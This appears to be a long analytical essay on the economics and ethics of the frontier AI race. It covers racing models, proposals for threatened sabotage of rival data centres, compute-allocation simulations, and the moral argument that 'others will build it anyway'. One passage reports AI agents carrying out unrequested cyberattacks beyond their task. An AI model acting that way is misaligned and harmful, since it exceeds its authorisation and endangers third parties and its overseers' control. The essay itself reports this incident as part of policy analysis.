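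Tan considers voluntary pauses unlikely to work because they do not change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, though, an agreement can help by changing what the players expect. Tan proposes two remedies that do change the payoffs. The first is a large deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to make the developer as cautious as society would want. He admits that nobody could pay this if D is the cost of global ruin. The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 44 per cent of it.

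### Learning by waiting

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that each learn more about a technology over time. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both states. At the highest level of knowledge, deployment is completely safe.

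Waiting can serve a state's own interests without any agreement, as long as its rival is not about to win. Military decisions can involve a similar conflict between performance and safety. President Eisenhower, for example, gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this raised the risk of an unintended war.

Their most surprising result is that a safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity, one state is ahead of the other. What they do depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state deploys it:

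- Below about 17 per cent, both states deploy it immediately.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold back.
- Above about 20 per cent, the leader can wait as well.

A safety technique that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop waiting. Further improvements would reduce the danger, because the states would already have stopped waiting. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share their safety work until it makes a big enough difference. These results are also best cases, because when the model has several equilibria, the paper studies the one with the least danger.

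The model also explains why a wide gap can be dangerous when enmity is high. A very hostile laggard with a usable but poorly understood technology may gamble on it, because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. This supports letting the follower draw level, which looks like the most generous part of the pacing strategy. But a laggard that is too weak to gamble becomes more dangerous as it approaches the leader, so the model doesn't support helping laggards in general. As in the Armstrong model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

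*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers another bargain, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both can have reason to keep it without an outside enforcer. But when being ahead is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

### Threatening sabotage

The only punishment in Fudenberg and Koh's model is a return to racing, which comes too late if the cheater's lead is already decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to threaten sabotage, which would be a stronger deterrent. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state might start by secretly spoiling a rival's training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. To make this less dangerous, the states would agree on the steps of escalation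 in advance, let one another see what their data centres are doing, and build them far from cities.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage would happen before the rival has the weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it would also slow both sides down, whereas states in a race try to slow their rivals and speed up their own work. The arrangement requires no central authority, but according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, discusses the further assumption that there is a stage at which outsiders can detect a project and still stop it in time.

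The main objection is that states cannot see one another's progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons. States can see chips and data centres but not better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model built for much less than its American competitors had spent on theirs. Progress may also come in bursts that end before spies can report them, and the work may be spread across many sites. Spying that reveals a rival's progress may also reveal how to overtake it.

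A state could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. The second mistake is easy to make when real bids are rare. Suppose a state watches 20 large projects, one of which aims at superintelligence. If its spies recognise that one 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect each of the others 10 per cent of the time, they will raise an average of 1.9 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. Waiting for better evidence could mean acting too late, and each state may strike first because it expects the other to.

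*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone endorses MAIM. On this view, the choice is between organised threats and improvised ones. This is a good reason to agree on warnings and limits, but it does not make intelligence about a rival's progress more reliable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm may learn about its rival's progress late, but what it learns is always true. If that information could be wrong, two firms that were both pacing might start a race by mistake. They could still slow down again, but an attack on a data centre cannot be undone.

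### Unknown hazards and new rivals

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know the hazard and agree about it. Real developers have no record of past disasters from which to estimate it, and one optimist can prevent restraint, as in the simpler games. In the example with milder competition, a firm that puts the hazard at 4 per cent races even if its rival puts it at 7 per cent and would prefer to pace. The firms must also know where the threshold is, but there is no agreed unit for measuring safety research or society's preparations.

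Most of the models also have only two players, though some of the results probably carry over to more. Tan expects a shared loss to cancel out in the same way among many players, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe obtain similar results with three. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh argue that their ceiling holds for any number of firms, because each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice. But their argument requires every firm to observe all the others and trust them to respond rationally, which becomes less plausible as the number of firms grows.

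No new developer can join the race in any of these models once it has started. A newcomer far below the threshold adds no danger at first, so the others would have time to persuade it to pace. But it can catch up more easily while they hold back, and firms that expect a series of newcomers have less to gain from pacing. A single entrant that thinks the hazard is below 5 per cent could eventually pass the threshold and expose every firm to the hazard. A common rule could bind that entrant whatever it believed.

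## What one company's restraint achieves, compared with a rule for all

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leading figures in the industry thought by the summer of 2026 that AI development might soon have to slow down, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan compares three racing companies with the same three under a rule that limits them all, and calculates how much of the rule's benefit one company could achieve by slowing down alone.

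### Three uses of computing power

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the company does. The company chooses what share to use for capability research and keeps that share constant throughout. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

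A disaster can come from running existing systems or from training stronger ones. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it at the usual rate cuts all later hazard by nearly two thirds. Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the time spent at each level. With Gan's numbers, the extra research time reduces the danger more than the longer exposure adds to it. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

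A disaster at any of the three companies destroys the value of all of them. If there is no disaster, each company is worth a fixed amount, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times that amount. A head start improves a company's odds, and one that finishes a year before two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55 per cent of the time.

### Two reasons to go too fast

If the three companies race, they spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If all three delayed by another month, their chance of avoiding disaster would rise by about a twelfth, from 25 to 27 per cent.

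A company that delays alone achieves only a third of that, or about 2.75 per cent, because it causes only a third of the hazard. The month's delay also lowers its expected value by about 2.75 per cent, 0.25 points because its profits arrive later and 2.5 because it is less likely to win the prize. It therefore has no reason to slow down further.

Deciding together, the three companies would choose differently for two reasons. Each company on its own ignores the protection that its delay gives its rivals (the hazard externality). Each also has an incentive to hurry for the prize (the contest), but the companies gain nothing as a group by hurrying, because somebody wins the prize at any speed. Gan removes these forces separately and together. The second column below shows the minimum amount by which a month's delay by all three must improve the chance of survival for the companies to accept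 it.

| Forces at work | Improvement needed | Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the difference between racing and the common rule. But if Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the difference. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A company that counts only a third of the benefit of delay needs three times as much benefit to accept any given sacrifice, including worse odds of winning the prize. Part of the risk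 requires both forces, so removing either one eliminates it, and the reduction is counted under whichever force Gan removes first.

Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent (69 per cent when removed first and 20 per cent when removed second), and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

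Gan also assumes that racing companies choose a research share of 50 per cent, and makes the contest just strong enough to produce that choice rather than measuring its strength. Anything else that makes real companies hurry, such as pressure from investors or a belief that the danger is small, would be counted in these figures as part of the contest.

Research continues under the common rule, even though its share of computing power is only 0.06 per cent. After 69 months a company has nearly 2,900 times as much computing power as it started with, so 0.06 per cent of it is more than its entire original supply. The rule depends on companies continuing to expand their data centres for almost six years while they hold back research. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best research share is 7.7 per cent and the risk is 47 per cent. Both versions of the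 rule maximise the companies' joint value, so they leave out the public's losses in a disaster and its benefits from getting better AI sooner.

### One company slows down alone

Gan then holds one company to a lower research share and lets its two rivals choose their best response.

| The restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company slows | Risk if all three follow the same limit | Part of the rule's benefit that one company achieves |
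|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent instead of speeding up. With one competitor almost out of the contest, each rival expects more of the prize and so has more to lose in a disaster. Most of the fall in risk still comes from the one company's restraint. Even if the rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent.

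Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times a company's other value. If the prize were any lower, a small slowdown by one company would make its rivals speed up.

The 57 per cent figure also depends on each company adding a separate hazard, so one company's restraint removes part of the danger whatever the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the most capable system. If that is right, and the rivals still slowed to 35 per cent, the risk would fall only to about 71 per cent. How much good one company's restraint does therefore depends on whether three dangerous systems are more dangerous than two.

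By Gan's formulas, a company that restrains itself alone reduces its chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1 per cent and its expected value by about a fifth, while each rival's expected value more than doubles. If all three companies kept to the common rule, each would have 3.3 times the expected value it has in the race. But a company that secretly returned to 50 per cent while the others complied would have 4.7 times its race value, so companies would not keep a voluntary promise.

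If the companies can choose only between 50 and 0.06 per cent, they face a prisoner's dilemma, even with a 75 per cent chance of disaster when all three race. In the earlier worked example, restraint became dominant at much lower risks because each developer lost several times more in a disaster than it could gain by racing. In Gan's model, a company can lose no more than its own value. Executives who also cared about their own or other people's lives would have a stronger reason to slow down than these companies do.

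One company's restraint might also achieve more than Gan's figures suggest if its rivals could respond during the race, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Audits that leave speed free

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from finishing early. It could still reduce the risk by making companies do more safety work.

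Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent. If the companies kept their research at 50 per cent, the risk would fall to about 46 per cent. But a safer race is also more attractive, so they raise research to 75 per cent and the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent. A common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4.1 per cent with the 25 per cent safety share, compared with 5.8 per cent with the usual 5 per cent share.

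Companies that put 75 per cent into research and 25 per cent into safety have nothing left for customers. They can do this only because the model ignores the revenue they earn along the way. Real companies would probably speed up less, in which case extra safety work would help more than Gan's figure suggests. Companies also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, and they lose between 26 and 34 per cent of the improvement across the cases Gan tests.

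The model cannot show whether the accord's audits would work. It also assumes that safety work happens alongside capability research. An auditor with the power to stop a training run would affect speed directly, but the accord sets no penalties. A law that only made the accord's audits compulsory would still let each company choose its own speed.

### Publishing every finding

Gan finds one other way to slow the race to the speed of the common rule. If all three companies publish their capability findings immediately, they work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and there is no longer a contest.

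Full publication also removes the hazard externality. One company's research now brings everyone's finishing date forward by a third as much as if all three did the same amount, and it adds a third as much hazard. The company still ignores its effects on the others, but these now include a benefit as well as a harm, in the same proportion, so it weighs the two as the group would. Removing the contest alone leaves research at 0.33 per cent, while full publication brings the average down to 0.06 per cent.

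Real releases fall short of this. A company that publishes late keeps a head start until it does, and research it never publishes gives it a private reason to hurry. Releasing a finished AI model while keeping the methods for the next one secret would therefore bring back much of the race. Foreign rivals can also use published findings, which the theoretical model leaves out.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that companies eventually spend perhaps 25 per cent of their computing power on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used that computing power for capability research would pay for all of it and give its competitors the benefit, so regulators would not have to decide which research counts as safety. The group is less keen on one country publishing all its AI research without an international agreement,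 though it says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgements about a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the three companies come from a scenario that AI Futures Project offers "for the sake of example". The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is. In the same scenario, a regime of independent risk assessments lowers the risk to 40 per cent. Gan sets how productive safety research is by assuming that a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period would also lower the risk to 40 per cent, although the group gave that figure for a different policy.

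The assumed research share of 50 per cent is easier to compare with real companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic used at least 73 per cent of its budget in the first half of 2026 for something other than serving paying customers, but that figure also covers free users and internal use. The exact share makes little difference to the result. If racing companies spend 75 per cent on research instead of 50, the risk rises from 75 to 79 per cent, and removing the contest first still closes about 92 per cent of the gap.

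Other inputs matter more. No contest, however strong or weak, makes the companies settle at 50 per cent if any one of these changes is made to the baseline:

- The takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.
- The chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12 per cent.
- The one-year pause leaves a risk above about 49 per cent, because safety research is less productive.
- Running existing systems causes more than about 79 per cent of the danger, and training stronger ones causes the rest.

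The first case is well within current forecasts, since the medians that Gan cites run from 9 to 18 months. A short takeoff makes each month more dangerous, so finishing early also reduces exposure to that danger. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, companies with a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months race even harder, spending 95 per cent on research.

In the second case, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push research above 50 per cent, even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed. If company leaders hold similar views, taking away the prize might not slow them much, but a common rule still could. At a risk of 10 per cent, a month's delay by all three improves their chance of survival by 0.63 per cent, which is more than the 0.25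 per cent they need as a group.

### A rival outside the rule

All these results leave out foreign developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a country that is six months behind, races at full speed and gets most of its early progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leading country's companies followed the common rule of 0.06 per cent, the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. The best constant research share that keeps the lead is 2.5 per cent. It lowers the global risk from 80 to 57 per cent, and the follower causes more than half of the remaining risk.

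The design of the rule also matters more when a rival is racing. AI Futures Project considers a cap on each company's monthly risk the ideal policy, partly because it slows development most when AI is most dangerous. But in Gan's model, a fixed cap raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader just when the follower can catch up by building its own highly capable system. AI Futures Project would loosen the cap if China accelerated, which might prevent this increase. In Gan's model, a simpler rule that reserves 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety lowers the global risk to 41 per cent, even though the follower never slows down.

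## "Others will build it anyway" as a weighing of risks and benefits

The companies in Gan's model hurry because each wants the prize. Executives who say they fear the technology usually give the less selfish reason that somebody else would build it if they didn't. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He added that even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

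The argument has four premises:

1. If one developer abstains, others will build advanced AI anyway.
2. They will build it about as soon.
3. The developer does not make the others faster or more careless by joining them.
4. The outcome is at least as good if the developer takes part as if it stays out.

Some people who support the fourth premise say only that abstaining changes nothing, so a developer that stays out gives up its profits without benefiting the world.

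Others argue that a rival would build it less safely. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that precautions are costly, so companies can afford them only if they have some market power and a lead over the trailing firms. If the leaders paused, the trailing firms would catch up and companies would take more risks. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reasons similarly against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that a worried company should stop regardless of what its rivals do. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, spend the time on alignment research, and release superintelligence just before a less careful rival does.

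A third version holds that only developers at the frontier can influence how everyone else builds. In the fourth, the rival is an authoritarian state. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Aschenbrenner's case for racing is based on the same fear.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, sees little difference between Alexander's plan and an openly nationalist one, because in both the good side must build a dangerous technology first to stay ahead of the bad side. Alexander replies, in a passage quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Supporters of the two plans would therefore start differently,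 but they would face the same calculation if every attempt at a pause failed.

### The calculation

Let B be the benefit of advanced AI and L the loss from a disaster, both measured against a world in which nobody builds it. If the developer builds, the risk of disaster is r1. If it abstains, others build with probability q, and the risk if they do is r2. Building is worth B − r1L, and abstaining is worth q(B − r2L). The table uses B = 1 and L = 10.

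| r1 | r2 | Value of building | Value of abstaining | Building is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | −0.5 | −q | q is above 50% |
| 20% | 20% | −1 | −q | never |
| 5% | 8% | 0.5 | 0.2q | always |
| 5% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.8q | q is below 62.5% |

In the first row, building advanced AI has a worse expected outcome than a world without it. Building is the better choice only because someone more dangerous may build it otherwise. In the second row, the developer's entry speeds everyone up and raises r1 to 20 per cent, which cancels its advantage. In the third row, building is worthwhile even if nobody else would do it.

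The argument therefore matters only to someone who thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, which here means a risk above 10 per cent. Decker sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone within the next three years. Someone who agrees, and sees no other great danger, doesn't need an argument about rivals to justify building for now. Even an optimist may have a reason to hold back if a rival is safer, as in the last row.

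Anyone who needs the argument would prefer that everyone stopped. In the first row, a common halt is worth 0 and building is worth −0.5. The argument can justify building while others build, but it also gives the builder a reason to support a rule that stops everyone.

Like Tan's model, the argument can justify building a technology however dangerous it is. Suppose r1 is 90 per cent, r2 is 95 per cent and q is 95 per cent. Building is worth −8 and abstaining about −8.1, so the developer should still build. Amodei, however, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A company that relied on replaceability alone could not promise this, because its decision would depend on what its rivals were going to do.

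The formula leaves out the developer's own profits. In the first row, a private gain of 0.2 would lead the developer to build once q exceeds 30 per cent instead of 50. A company with a lot of money at stake can therefore find the argument convincing at values of q too low to convince a disinterested observer with the same view of the risks.

### Whether others would build

Few companies can afford to work at the frontier. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five in the United States and one in China, and said that the Chinese company's place depended on how many chips it could get.

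Even with few rivals, q can be high. If a developer has four rivals and each is independently 50 per cent likely to continue, the chance that at least one continues is 94 per cent. For q to fall below 50 per cent, each of the four would have to be more than 84 per cent likely to stop.

But the rivals' decisions are not independent, because many of them use the same argument. Suppose five developers all use the first row's numbers. If each expects the others to build, all five build, and if each expects the others to stop, none builds. This is a stag hunt, in which the belief that others will build can again be self-fulfilling. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Amodei says the belief that doom is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling.

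Governments can also change q. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others. The best reply is that a single company can't regulate its rivals, so it must treat q as fixed. That is fair for today's decision, but a company can also campaign for regulation while it builds. The researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

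A company can also learn something about q by pausing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company pause its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. Suppose the pause shortens its lead, so that its risk on resuming is 16 per cent instead of 15. With the other numbers from the first row, the company gets 0 if everyone else stops and −0.6 if it has to resume. Pausing is then better than building straight away if the chance that the others will follow is above 17 per cent, whereas a permanent stop requires a chance above 50 per cent. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

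### What a delay is worth

Amodei claims that others would build AI "nearly as fast", which allows for some delay. Even if q is 1, a delay can be valuable if people use it to make AI safer. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, although he means a slowdown that companies coordinate.

Suppose others are certain to build, and each year of delay lowers the risk from their AI by a fifth. In the first row, abstaining becomes better if it delays them by more than about 15 months, because r2 then falls from 20 per cent to below 15. If the risk instead halves every year, a five-month delay is enough. Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and every year without advanced AI may mean many such deaths. If each year of delay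 loses a twentieth of B, the 15-month threshold rises to 18 months.

A single company can seldom delay AI by that much, because its rivals can reach the same point once its lead runs out. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. If r2 falls by a fifth per year of delay, a month's delay would lower it only from 20 to about 19.6 per cent. But a short lead also weakens the case for building, because Alexander's plan depends on leaders having time to work on safety at the end, and a company a month ahead would have only that month.

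The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. For a similar reason, Alexander wants to save the lead until the last moment, when researchers can work with systems on the brink of superintelligence. On this view, a company that stops now uses up its lead when a delay is least useful.

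This is a good reason to prefer a late pause if the company will still have its lead. But until then it has to keep advancing the frontier, and it may reach the critical moment with no lead left. Time is also useful for more than research. Amodei now says slowing down would give society more time to deliberate about how to use AI, and a delay in 2023 could have helped with that even if researchers had learned nothing from the models.

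### Whether joining speeds up the rest

A safer developer can make the world more dangerous by hurrying its rivals. In the first row with q at 90 per cent, building is better only while r1 is below 19 per cent. If the developer's own work alone would put the risk at 15 per cent, speeding up the race can add up to four points before abstaining becomes the better choice.

Amodei acknowledges a "real tension" because being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field. Shaya Zarkesh, who led the company's internal research infrastructure team, left in 2026 and published an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. According to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's belief that it must lead, because only it will take the right precautions, has accelerated the race and made it harder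 for companies to cooperate. If he is right, the belief raises r1 by speeding up development, and also raises q because companies that cannot cooperate are less likely to stop together.

A defender of the company could answer that the damage depends on when a developer joins. A second developer gives the first a new reason to hurry, while a sixth changes much less. A company that closes also cannot take back the methods it has published or the investment its success has drawn into the field. Someone could therefore consistently think that Anthropic should never have started but should now continue. How much rivals would slow down if one company dropped out is a separate question, and in Gan's model the answer depends on the size of the prize.

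### Whether every builder can be the safer one

At a q of 90 per cent and an r2 of 20 per cent, a developer needs to be only slightly more than one percentage point safer than its rivals to justify building. Nobody can measure the risk of a future disaster that precisely, and five developers can each believe they have this advantage, though they cannot all be right. If the true risk is 20 per cent for all five, each has made a small error in its own favour, and together they have created a race that each considers worse than no AI.

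Errors in this direction are also the most likely to matter, because a developer that underestimates its own risk will enter the race, while an equally worried one that overestimates it will stay out. This is the unilateralist's curse again, applied to developers' beliefs about themselves.

Recent accidents give some reason to doubt that there are large differences between companies. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. He thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

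Still, some developers may be more careful than others, and outsiders can form a view about which. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, but counts in the company's favour that its current models are obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be inadequate. The first row could describe such a company, since r1 is below r2 but well above the 10 per cent at which building would be worthwhile for its own sake. Good behaviour by today's models is also only indirect evidence about much more capable systems.

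When the estimates are this uncertain, it matters who has the burden of proof. Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that the obvious response to something that might kill everyone is to stop building it, and that anyone who continues needs a very good reason. Someone who goes only by expected outcomes can reply that abstaining is also risky if others are likely to build, so neither choice deserves the benefit of the doubt. But this reply works only if others are in fact likely to build, which is one of the things the builder has to show.

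### When the rival is an authoritarian state

So far B has been the same whoever builds, but people who fear China may think AI would be less beneficial in its hands even if nothing went wrong. Suppose the risk of disaster is 15 per cent whoever builds, but safe AI is worth only 0.5 if an authoritarian state controls it. Building is worth −0.5 and abstaining −q, so building is again better if q is above 50 per cent. If authoritarian control is worth −0.5, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. This version of the argument does not require the developer to be any safer than its rival.

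Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and why that lead would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Like Katzke and Futerman, he doubts that the United States would still control its own systems if AI became powerful enough to make these factors irrelevant. In that case, r1 would be higher too.

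*ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without being aggressive abroad. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression. An American lead would protect them from this only if it also stopped China from building AI. A state's past restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage, but that is true of any state.

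The authoritarian version also gives countries a stronger reason to build than it gives companies. If one of several American companies at the frontier abstains, the others are still there, so its absence could by itself put China ahead only if it had been well ahead of them.

Even for countries, Amodei's argument counts against a long halt more than a short one. He believes that denying autocracies chips and the equipment to make them could hold them back for a few years, and that democracies could use this "buffer" to build AI more carefully. A slowdown during those years would not need China's consent. In January he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", though he thought a slight one possible. By September he was calling on companies in democratic countries to coordinate limits on their speed, with government support, but in November he still rejected a halt or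 pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### The race to the top

Amodei's main answer to the charge that Anthropic speeds up the race is that it also makes its rivals safer. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes others to adopt them. He insists that the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Rivals can also use the safety methods such a company publishes, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. He claims that a company run this way can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

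Amodei's main example of how this works is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

A new developer can increase the total risk even if it is safer than its rivals, because it usually adds to their number instead of replacing one of them. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, for a total risk of 18.5 per cent. A fifth developer with a risk of only 3 per cent raises the total to 21 per cent. It reduces the total only if its example lowers each rival's risk below about 4.3 per cent. A careful developer can reduce the risk more easily if only the first system to be finished matters, since it may then finish first and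 prevent a worse developer from doing so.

CA23 agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But nobody has measured by how much, and Amodei's evidence is his own account of what rivals became interested in, which may differ from what they did. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the recruitment effect but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of the practice's importance. The practices that attract recruits may also not be the ones that do most to prevent a disaster.

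Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and is drawing its rivals into both races. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote but believes the effect is weaker there. They disagree about whether the extra influence a company gains by being first, rather than staying slightly behind the frontier, is worth the extra speed.

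Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. If the race to the top succeeded completely, every rival would become as careful as Anthropic and r2 would fall to r1. In the first row of the table, r1 is 15 per cent, so the outcome would still be worse than if nobody built advanced AI. Amodei can reject this conclusion because he believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". If he is right, the risk is low enough to make building worthwhile for its own sake, and he does not need to argue that others would build it anyway.

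## Whether being replaceable excuses the builder

Even if Amodei is right that others would build advanced AI nearly as fast, a company may still be wrong to build it. Moral philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether "someone else would do it" justifies doing harm, mostly using weapons as their example.

### George and the weapons laboratory

*Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) debates the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Bernard Williams, who wrote the case against, describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and no job. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get George a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the older man replies that the research will go on without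 George, and that if he refuses, the post will go to someone who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, and he also objects to how easily the utilitarian reaches it. If only the outcome matters, it makes no difference whether George brings it about himself or lets someone else do so. People are then as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine Williams calls negative responsibility.

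Williams sees this as an attack on George's integrity, the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions. George may have built his life around opposing such weapons, but the utilitarian counts that commitment as one satisfaction among many and expects him to drop it when other people's plans change which choice has the best overall outcome. Williams's objection doesn't depend on George being miserable in the laboratory, since a utilitarian could include that misery in the calculation and would probably find that it made little difference.

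Williams allows that it can sometimes be right to do harm that someone else would otherwise do. In his other example, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier, Pedro, will kill all twenty. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably, but not obviously, right that Jim should shoot. He doesn't fully explain why Jim's case differs from George's, but he suggests it may matter that the people at risk are standing in front of Jim. Jim also knows exactly what he will achieve, whereas George can only guess how much harm his slower work would prevent.

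### The bandits and the beans

Jonathan Glover's essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a similar scientist and the same defence of British arms sales to apartheid South Africa. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that if this is a good defence, it is hard to think of a crime it would not cover, since somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Most people would not take the defence seriously in those cases, but Glover thinks it is very hard for anyone who judges acts by their consequences to refute.

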